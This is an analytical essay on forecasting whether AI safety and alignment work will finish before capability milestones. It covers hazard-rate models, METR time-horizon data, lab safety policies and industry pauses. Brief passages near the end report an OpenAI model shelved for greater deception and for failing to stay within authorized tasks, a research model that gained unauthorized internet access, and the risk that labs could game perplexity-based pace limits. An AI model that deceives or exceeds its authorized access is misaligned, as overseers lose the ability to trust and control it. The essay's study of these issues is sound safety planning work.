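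With constant hazard rates and a 15-year median for AGI, a 10% chance of solving the problem first implies a median of 135 years for the solution, while the London group had said 15 years. Some of the gap may come from different definitions, since the group suggested asking a panel of 15 experts whether a proposed solution would make advanced AI beneficial, but hadn't settled on a standard. The gap probably also reflects who answered, because a few optimists at one meeting don't represent the field, and forecasters who doubt that a solution will ever come have no date to give.

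### When the tail begins to matter

The 2022 estimate also shows how a forecast solution date should move as time passes. Suppose no one has solved alignment by the start of 2027. Under the normal distribution, 84% of the original probability remains, and the median moves to about 2039. The alternative in the table is a lognormal duration measured from 2022, with a median of 15 years and a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. It starts with the same median date but has a much longer tail.

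The last two columns give the chance that the solution arrives before the capability, if the capability is also still absent on the date in the first column. The capability has a constant hazard rate, with a median wait of ten more years from that date.

| No solution by the start of | Median date, normal | Median date, lognormal | Solution first, normal | Solution first, lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
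| 2027 | 2039 | 2040 | 47% | 43% |
| 2037 | 2044 | 2051 | 62% | 40% |
| 2047 | 2051 | 2064 | 72% | 37% |

The two shapes give nearly the same results in 2027. By 2047 their medians are 13 years apart, and the choice of shape determines whether safety work is clearly more likely than the capability to finish first, or less likely.

Arguing about tails is therefore a poor use of time while a milestone is well short of its median date, but becomes important once that date has passed. The capability timeline matters in both periods. If the median forecast in 2027 put the capability three years away instead of ten, the chance that the solution comes first would be 16% under the normal distribution and 19% under the lognormal. That change in timeline moves the 2027 forecast by 24 to 31 percentage points, compared with three or four for a change in the distribution's shape.

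### When one cause moves both dates

AI that speeds up research can bring both dates forward. If it multiplies both hazard rates by the same factor, the chance that safety comes first, s/(s + c), stays the same. Slower processes such as legislation would still have fewer years to catch up. The table starts with medians of 15 years for safety and 8 for the capability, then applies different speed-ups.

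| Speed-up of capability research | Speed-up of safety research | Chance that safety comes first |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 35% |
| 2 times | None | 21% |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 24% |
| 2 times | 2 times | 35% |
| 2 times | 4 times | 52% |

Whether safety research keeps up with capability research depends first on its share of the AI labour. Suppose a laboratory has 100 capability researchers and 10 safety researchers, and AI adds the equivalent of 200 people to capability work, tripling it. To triple safety research, AI must add the equivalent of 20 people, or 9% of all the AI labour. If only half of what AI produces in safety research is usable, it must add 40, or 17%, and a laboratory that divided AI labour in the same proportions as its human staff would fall behind on safety.

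The usable fraction depends largely on how easily someone can check the work, so an effort clock shouldn't count all AI research equally. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify an answer. It notes that harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much.

More direct evidence comes from a safety research task, designing new evaluations of AI systems. METR gave this task to AI models, and its staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results reflect one organization's judgement of current models and could change quickly, but they suggest that AI was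 helping capability research more than some kinds of safety research in late 2026.

When AI speeds up some parts of a safety project much more than others, the total speed-up can be small. If AI does the checkable half of a project ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the project takes 55% of its former time (0.05 + 0.5), which is a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

Suppose the hazard rates for the capability and the safety work are correlated, and there are two equally likely worlds. In the fast one, AI greatly accelerates research, and the rates are 0.5 per year for the capability and 0.25 for the safety work. In the slow one, both rates are a tenth as high. The chance that the safety work finishes first is 33% in each world, and so 33% overall.

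A forecaster who treated the dates as independent would also include two combinations that cannot occur:

| Capability rate | Safety rate | Can it occur? | Chance that safety comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | Yes | 33% |
| Slow | Slow | Yes | 33% |
| Slow | Fast | No | 83% |
| Fast | Slow | No | 5% |

The average of all four rows is 39%, which is too high. Safety is behind in this example, and assuming independence gives it a chance to catch up when safety research is fast and capability progress is slow. If safety had been ahead, the same error would have made its chances look too low. So the London group's independence assumption doesn't necessarily make its 58.7% too optimistic.

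Suppose that in the fast world AI helps with only half of the safety work, as above. The safety rate there is 1.8 times the slow rate instead of ten times, and the chance that safety comes first in that world falls to 8%. The overall chance falls from 33% to 21%. AI still brings both dates forward, so they remain linked, but capability research gets most of the benefit.

**Plans that need the capability first.** A plan like OpenAI's, which relies on an automated alignment researcher, can't finish before that researcher exists, so the relevant chance is that it finishes before the next capability, superintelligence. In April 2022 Metaculus forecasters put the median gap between AGI and superintelligence at about six months, with a 25% chance of less than seven weeks and a 75% chance of less than 27 months.

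If the safety work would take a median of two years with AI's help, and both hazard rates are constant, it has a 6/30, or 20%, chance of finishing within the gap. A wider distribution that roughly matches all three Metaculus figures gives about 30%, because it allows for more long gaps. Most of the chance of success comes from scenarios in which progress slows after AGI.

### Capability timelines in late 2026

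METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast AI capabilities are advancing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is predicted to complete at a given success rate. METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended the measure to much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

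*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), reports that METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and found a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success. If the horizon kept doubling every four months from there, it would reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, around August 2028. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated an analysis of METR's data while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, but with a four-month doubling time, that would move the date of any given horizon by only about five months.

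A larger uncertainty is how well performance on these tasks predicts performance in real research. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the human times come from people with little prior knowledge of the project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. That gap is a little over five doublings, or a delay of 20 to 21 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam also found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one, so the delay could keep growing.

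There is also evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the main estimate, which is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Considering all its evidence, METR put the plausible range at about 1.3 to 3 times, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports.

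The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times during the year. It defines an "automated coder" as an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its "superhuman AI researcher" meets a similar standard for AI research as a whole.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029 |
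| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters: 2027 |

The first two rows come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), which attributes the change mainly to faster progress in coding. The August medians come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and are very uncertain. Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070.

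In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's report on Anthropic was the largest single influence on their revision. They calculated that the report implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even their most aggressive model had given that a probability below 4%. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they aren't directly comparable with forecasts for safety work if a pause is a real possibility.

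The group had moved in the other direction a year earlier. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) says that the group's timelines lengthened during 2025 and that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in its AI 2027 scenario. A forecaster who adopted the group's median on any of these dates would have had to revise it substantially within months.

Participants in an earlier survey gave rapid acceleration much lower odds. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. They asked whether, before 2029, there would be two years of AI progress at three or more times the average pace of 2018–2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When participants assumed that AI already outperformed human researchers on open-ended,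 month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so the two groups mostly agreed. The survey was a small pilot, and some participants may have changed their minds since METR's later report on Anthropic. The percentages also don't translate directly into a date for a superhuman AI researcher, which is a different milestone from a threefold acceleration.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists several people who revised their forecasts after reading the report on Anthropic, including the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain.

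A capability can also arrive before anyone agrees that it has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. A safety measure tied to that threshold could have been late for almost four months without anyone recording a missed date. A forecast therefore needs to define the capability as carefully as the safety milestone.

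### How past forecasts of AI progress did

In the few early tests of such forecasts, capabilities arrived sooner than expected. In August 2021, a machine-learning research group started a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of June 30, 2022. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
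| Specialist knowledge | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Image recognition under deliberate attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The first two results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The last benchmark, which measures a safety property called robustness, was the only one on which AI did worse than forecast. The organizer found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities might be outpacing safety. But this is a single safety benchmark in one field, and the shortfall of 3.8 points was within the range that forecasters thought reasonable. The contest is better evidence that people underestimated AI's progress in mathematics than that they overestimated its progress in safety.

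Forecasts of benchmark scores had improved by 2025. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress over that year. Their median forecast was almost exactly right for research engineering and advanced mathematics, too high for one coding benchmark (88% forecast, 81% actual) and too low for a cybersecurity benchmark (62% forecast, 82% actual). They expected three leading companies to have combined annualized revenues of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. That miss matters for safety planning because such a rating often determines when safeguards have to be ready.

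Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give the superforecasters' 8% less weight than their general forecasting record would suggest. It is weaker evidence about dates decades away, since someone can underestimate next year's benchmark scores and still be right that automating whole occupations takes much longer.

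It can also be hard to tell how far off a forecast is. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra called the forecast "much too conservative". But the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and the best models could already complete most of the others.

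### What a slip costs under different timelines

The earlier estimate for interpretability was a 10% chance that by the end of 2027 the field would meet an outsider's test for detecting most problems in a model. If the hazard rate is constant, the median wait is about seven years. If bad news then cut the chance to 5%, the median wait would rise to about 15 years. The table compares both forecasts with three capability timelines. The first timeline is close to the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher, and the other two illustrate slower progress.

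| Median time until the capability | Chance that safety comes first | The same, after the bad news |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12% | 6% |
| 5 years | 41% | 25% |
| 23 years | 76% | 61% |

These figures treat the dates as independent. If a one-year capability timeline also meant that AI doubled the speed of interpretability research, the 12% would rise to 22%.

The bad news halves the chance that the safety work finishes in time if the capability is a year away, but reduces it by only about a fifth if the capability is 23 years away. A forecaster who gives equal weight to the first and last timelines would report a 44% chance before the bad news and 34% after it. Both averages are far from the chance under either timeline, so reporting the rows separately, with the weight on each, is more informative.

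## Planning safety work around an uncertain completion date

A forecaster can assign a probability to each capability timeline, but a laboratory or funder has to divide one budget among them.

### Which date to plan for

The median date is the right target only if being late costs no more than being early. Suppose a safeguard will be ready on a chosen date. Moving that date a month later saves C_early if the capability still hasn't arrived, because the team can do other work in the meantime. It costs C_late if the capability has arrived, because people go unprotected for another month. The two effects balance when

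p = C_early / (C_early + C_late)

If finishing safety work a month after the capability arrives is as bad as finishing a month before, the target is the median arrival date, by which the capability has a 50% probability of having arrived. If a month of lateness is nine times as bad as a month of earliness, the target is the date by which that probability is 10%.

In *AI Risk timelines*, Colbourn (2026) argues for the 10% date because AGI could lead to human extinction. He treats that date as the deadline for a global treaty banning superintelligence. In January 2026 he placed it within the year, though he acknowledged that other forecasts pointed to 2027. The stakes justify aiming earlier than the median, but they don't justify 10% in particular. If finishing late is 99 times as bad as finishing early, the same formula gives the 1% date, which may be too soon to finish any of the work.

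A commenter objected that the forecasts behind Colbourn's figure used poor indicators of AGI, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. Colbourn replied that a single system able to pass all the tests would be general enough to automate AI research. The dispute matters more for an early date than for a median, because a loose definition can account for most of the probability a forecast assigns to the first year or two.

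Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests planning for roughly the 30th-percentile date. In the formula, this corresponds to treating lateness as 2.3 times as bad as earliness. Delaney bases the suggestion on other considerations, such as how few people would have time to help if AI came soon, and how much easier it is to switch from short-term plans to long-term ones than the reverse.

A forecast's 10% date and its median date can be years apart. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027, about two and a half years before his median date. Safety work may also finish later than planned. Based on the IT schedule data, a monitoring system that should take 24 months has a 10% chance of taking more than five years. A laboratory that needs to be 90% sure of having a safeguard by mid-2027 doesn't have enough time for such a system, so it would have to build something much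 smaller.

The main drawback of planning around an early date is that it rules out slower work. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. He puts the chance within three years at 10%, and a planner who used that date as a strict cutoff would reject the book.

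Ord recommends hedging, which means giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify. He thinks governments hedge too little, while people who already work on AI risk may hedge too much. He also warns that the public hears a named year as a prediction. When well-calibrated forecasters name dates by which they give an event a 10% chance, nine out of ten of those dates will pass without the event, and people may then dismiss the forecasters.

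Planning around the early date makes most sense for a safeguard that a team can realistically finish in time and whose absence would be disastrous. When choosing between research projects, it is better to average over all the possible dates.

### Quick measures and deep problems

Suppose a team can choose between two projects. One is quick and has an 80% chance of delivering a value of 1 within a year. The other is a deep problem that has been open for eight years, and solving it is worth 4. Under the time-invariant Laplace rule, the chance of solving it within d more years is d/(8 + d). The table gives the expected value of each plan if the capability arrives after one, two or five years and work finished later has no value.

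| Capability arrives after | Quick project only | Deep problem only | Quick project, then deep problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| 2 years | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.24 |
| 5 years | 0.8 | 1.54 | 2.13 |

Over two years, the two projects have the same expected value, because the deep problem has a 20% chance of being solved and 4 × 20% is 0.8. Over five years, that chance rises to 38%, and the deep problem has the higher expected value. If cumulative effort on it doubles every year, its chance of being solved within two years rises to 75% and its expected value to 3.

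Suppose the capability has a 10% chance of arriving after one year, a 40% chance after three and a 50% chance after ten. The deep problem is then worth 1.59 on average, twice as much as the quick project. A planner who looked only at the one-year date would choose the quick project and stop there. Doing the quick project and then the deep one is worth 2.18, so a team that can do both has little reason to choose between them.

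This comparison assumes that nobody else is working on the deep problem. If the team would supply only a tenth of the total effort over the next two years, leaving would lower the chance of a solution from 20% to about 18%. The team's contribution would then be worth about 0.07, far less than a quick project that nobody else would do. The same applies when effort is doubling because other people are joining, since a 75% chance of a solution is then partly a reason to leave the problem to them.

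Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) examines how the value of work depends on when people do it. Work on a distant risk suffers from what he calls nearsightedness, because it may address the wrong problem or later researchers with better tools could do it more easily. He thought specific research done when he was writing could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

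Other work is worth more if it comes early. Early changes of direction and training have longer to help, and early recruits can bring in more recruits. Ord also included serial depth, where each stage has to wait for the one before it, though he was least certain how much this mattered. Serial depth is the main objection to always doing the quick project first. If a deep problem needs 16 stages of three months each, a team that starts a year late can't recover the year by hiring more people.

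Ord therefore recommended spending about a decade mostly on setting direction and building up the field, with more direct research in later decades. He relied on surveys in which the median expert expected human-level AI in 2040 or 2050. The same reasoning favors doing direct research sooner when the capability may be only a few years away, because researchers can see the problem more clearly and recruitment has less time to expand the field. For example, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would grow by 21–56% in two years and reach 2.6–9.3 times its current size in ten.

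**How much to favour early scenarios.** Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. An extra unit of work then adds less the more work the problem will receive in total, and an early scenario leaves less time for others to contribute. His first model multiplies three ratios:

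(value of early work) / (value of later work) = (p_early / p_later) × (n_early / n_later) × (r_later / r_early)

Here p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work the problem will receive before the solution is needed. Estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product is 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable even though that scenario was much less likely.

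The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase today persists as the field grows. Under this assumption, only the probabilities and the amount of past work matter. The median estimates give 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them.

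The inputs were very uncertain. The first model gives 0.12 with everyone's lowest figures and 153 with everyone's highest. The probabilities have also changed since 2015. If the two scenarios were equally likely and the other medians still held, even the second model would favour the early scenario, by three to one. The other ratios have surely changed too, so this result indicates only the direction of the change.

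Forethought reaches a less one-sided conclusion in a note it describes as rough. It argues that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if AI research is fully automated in two to ten years. It suggests that people who can do useful work immediately should focus on the earlier part of that range and funders on the later part, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly. It also estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if automation came by 2035 instead of by 2027, mainly because rapid progress makes extreme concentrations of power more likely. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

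Funders can also wait too long. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that they should probably be spending more now. Money saved for a later deadline may not exist by then. The FTX Foundation, one of the two funders the paper named as crucial, collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it.

### Continuing, replacing or stopping overdue work

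Whether to continue a late project depends on what the remaining work would require and deliver, compared with the alternatives. Lateness alone is not a reason to stop, because the time already spent is gone either way.

In the earlier example, the monitoring system planned for 24 months is still unfinished at month 36. Someone proposes a simpler design that would take 18 months from scratch. The table applies the power law from the IT schedule data to both.

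| Option | Median remaining time | Chance of finishing within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at month 36 | 13 months | 69% |
| Continue at month 72 | 25 months | 48% |
| Start the replacement | 22 months | 58% |

At month 36, the late project is the better choice even though it is a year overdue. The replacement's median time to completion becomes shorter only after about month 63. A manager who took the 18-month estimate at face value would switch at month 51, a year too soon. The new plan looks better than the old one partly because its problems haven't had time to appear.

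The laboratory could also run both projects. If their delays would have different causes, the chance that at least one finishes by month 60 is 87%. Running both helps much less if they need the same three specialists.

The planner can compare the expected value of one more year on a research problem with what the researchers would produce elsewhere. Suppose they are the only people working on the deep problem worth 4, and could produce 0.3 a year elsewhere. After eight years without a solution, the chance of one in the next year is 1/9, so continuing for that year is worth 0.44. The value falls to 0.31 after 12 years and 0.29 after 13. Since 0.29 is less than they could produce elsewhere, they should then move on unless they have had encouraging results.

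Looking one year ahead works here because the chance of completion keeps falling, but it can be badly wrong for an engineering project whose hazard rate is rising. If a system has a 5% chance of completion this year and a 60% chance next year, judging it only on this year's chance could lead planners to cut its funding before the year in which it will probably finish.

Some good reasons to stop work have nothing to do with lateness. Another team may have solved the problem, or the models may have changed so much that the method no longer applies. After Anthropic dropped its redundant check of training data, it ran the check again on a sample, and the check still flagged nothing. An occasional repeat like this takes little effort and helps a team find out whether stopping was a mistake.

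A team can also stop only part of a project. When Anthropic retired its goal on Claude's Constitution, it kept the promise to update the public text. A planner with an overdue project should ask which finished parts are useful on their own before cancelling the rest.

Before a project is late, it helps to choose the conditions for stopping it. A team could agree at the outset to move half its staff to other work if no method has found planted faults in a current model by a certain review. Without such an agreement, requests for another six months usually come from the people who know most about the project and have most to lose if it ends.

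### Calendar dates and capability thresholds

A developer can promise a safeguard by a calendar date or by the time its models reach a stated capability. Starting in September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relied on capability thresholds. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place, and it committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't provide them. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped the pause commitment and introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public, dated goals.

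When Anthropic announced the change, it credited the old policy's thresholds with pushing it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025. But it had found it far harder than expected to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

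Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but this mostly hadn't happened. Some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND said that protecting models against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Williams and Freund write that the old policy also gave a company an incentive not to admit it had crossed a threshold, because it would then face a pause.

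Critics replied that the new policy relies too much on trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that the policy doesn't require anything to happen before a model's release. Anthropic promises a strong argument for safety in some circumstances, but it also decides whether the argument is strong. He worried that the company would no longer maintain the practical ability to pause. He also pointed out that risk reports every three to six months are slow when new models appear about every two months, although Anthropic has to update its analysis when it releases a model.

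Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, partly because the old policy had an escape clause for cases where competitors lacked similar safeguards. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it was likely to break. But they thought dropping the commitment made the release of a dangerously risky model more likely, and that other companies might copy the weaker promises without the added transparency. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of the policy that it could still pause whenever it considered this appropriate.

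Events in November 2026 support Anthropic's point about ambiguity. The policy has a threshold for AI assistance that doubles the pace of AI capabilities progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on November 10 Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but a safeguard due "when a model crosses the threshold" would have been due if judged by the November 10 statement and not if judged by the model's documentation.

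The same events show that a threshold changes little if its consequences are weak. Under version 3.0, as Williams and Freund describe it, reaching the automated research threshold committed Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap, which it was already doing.

Even with better tests, a safeguard will be late by however long it takes to build if work on it begins only when a capability threshold is reached. The trigger therefore has to come earlier, and the schedule data can help estimate roughly how much earlier. Suppose a laboratory wants a safeguard ready when AI can complete tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours, and the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months.

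| Time allowed for a safeguard planned to take 12 months | Doublings in that time | Time horizon at which work should start |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months, if the plan holds | 3 | 250 hours |
| 30 months, for a 90% chance of finishing | 7.5 | 11 hours |

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about that level in February 2026. A cautious laboratory would have had to begin then, while the danger still looked remote.

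Fixed dates avoid disputes over measurement because anyone can check whether a date has passed. But a date is connected to the risk only if someone chose it with a capability forecast in mind. Anthropic partly chose its dates this way. It thinks its systems could fully automate or greatly accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then. If the forecast changes, Anthropic will need to update the dates to keep them connected to the risk.

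The most reasonable arrangement sets dates for starting and finishing the safety work and uses a threshold to decide whether a model can be released. Ambiguity about whether a model has crossed the threshold is then less damaging, because preparation doesn't depend on anyone declaring the model dangerous. The ambiguity still matters at release, and the record so far favours letting someone outside the company decide. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but disagreed about whether they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. If Anthropic had judged alone, it would have published only its own view.

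### Delaying the capability

If safety work can't finish in time, a developer can hold back the capability. OpenAI did this several times in 2026. Axios reported that on August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. When work resumed, frontier training ran without live internet access.

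In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

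This is the kind of pre-release check that Mowshowitz found missing from Anthropic's policy, and it shows that a company can delay a valuable product for safety reasons. But OpenAI set the standard and judged the result itself. A shelved model also remains in the laboratory, where it could still help with research or cause an accident.

How much a delay helps depends on how long the safety work needs. The table shows how different delays would change the 12% chance, given earlier, that interpretability work finishes before a capability with a median wait of one year arrives. It assumes that hazard rates are constant and that safety research continues at its normal speed except where stated.

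| Delay | Chance that safety comes first |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Everyone stops capability work for one year | 20% |
| Everyone does capability work at half speed | 22% |
| One of three equal developers stops for good | 17% |
| Capability and safety work both run at half speed | 12% |

An 11-day pause by everyone would add about a quarter of a percentage point. OpenAI's pauses were therefore too short to help much with open research problems, but long enough to fix a specific fault such as an unsafe network connection. The last row matters because safety researchers increasingly depend on AI, so a slowdown that deprives them of better models could lose its benefit.

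In late 2026 the leaders of both companies proposed slowing the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the benefits are large. He still wants companies to slow down enough to manage the risks. His outline for legislation includes outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without human limits), and rules for the pace of frontier development.

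Colbourn calls for a global pause because he thinks alignment can't be solved in time and even a small chance of AGI this year is an emergency. Amodei, by contrast, believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer thought so. His worry about authoritarian states also applies, though less strongly, to a slowdown, because any delay that rivals don't match reduces the leader's advantage. In his earlier essay, he tried to address this by proposing both talks with China and continued limits on chip exports.

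The row for three equal developers shows why coordination matters. If one stops, the chance that safety comes first rises by five percentage points, and even this assumes that the other two don't speed up to take its customers. A company that stops may also lose its influence over the others, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause commitment. These are good arguments for seeking an agreement, but much weaker ones for releasing a model that has failed the company's own tests.

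Any limit on pace also needs a measure. The Next Web reported on November 30 that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with developers required to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that using it would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning. A company could then stay under the limit while its models kept getting more capable.
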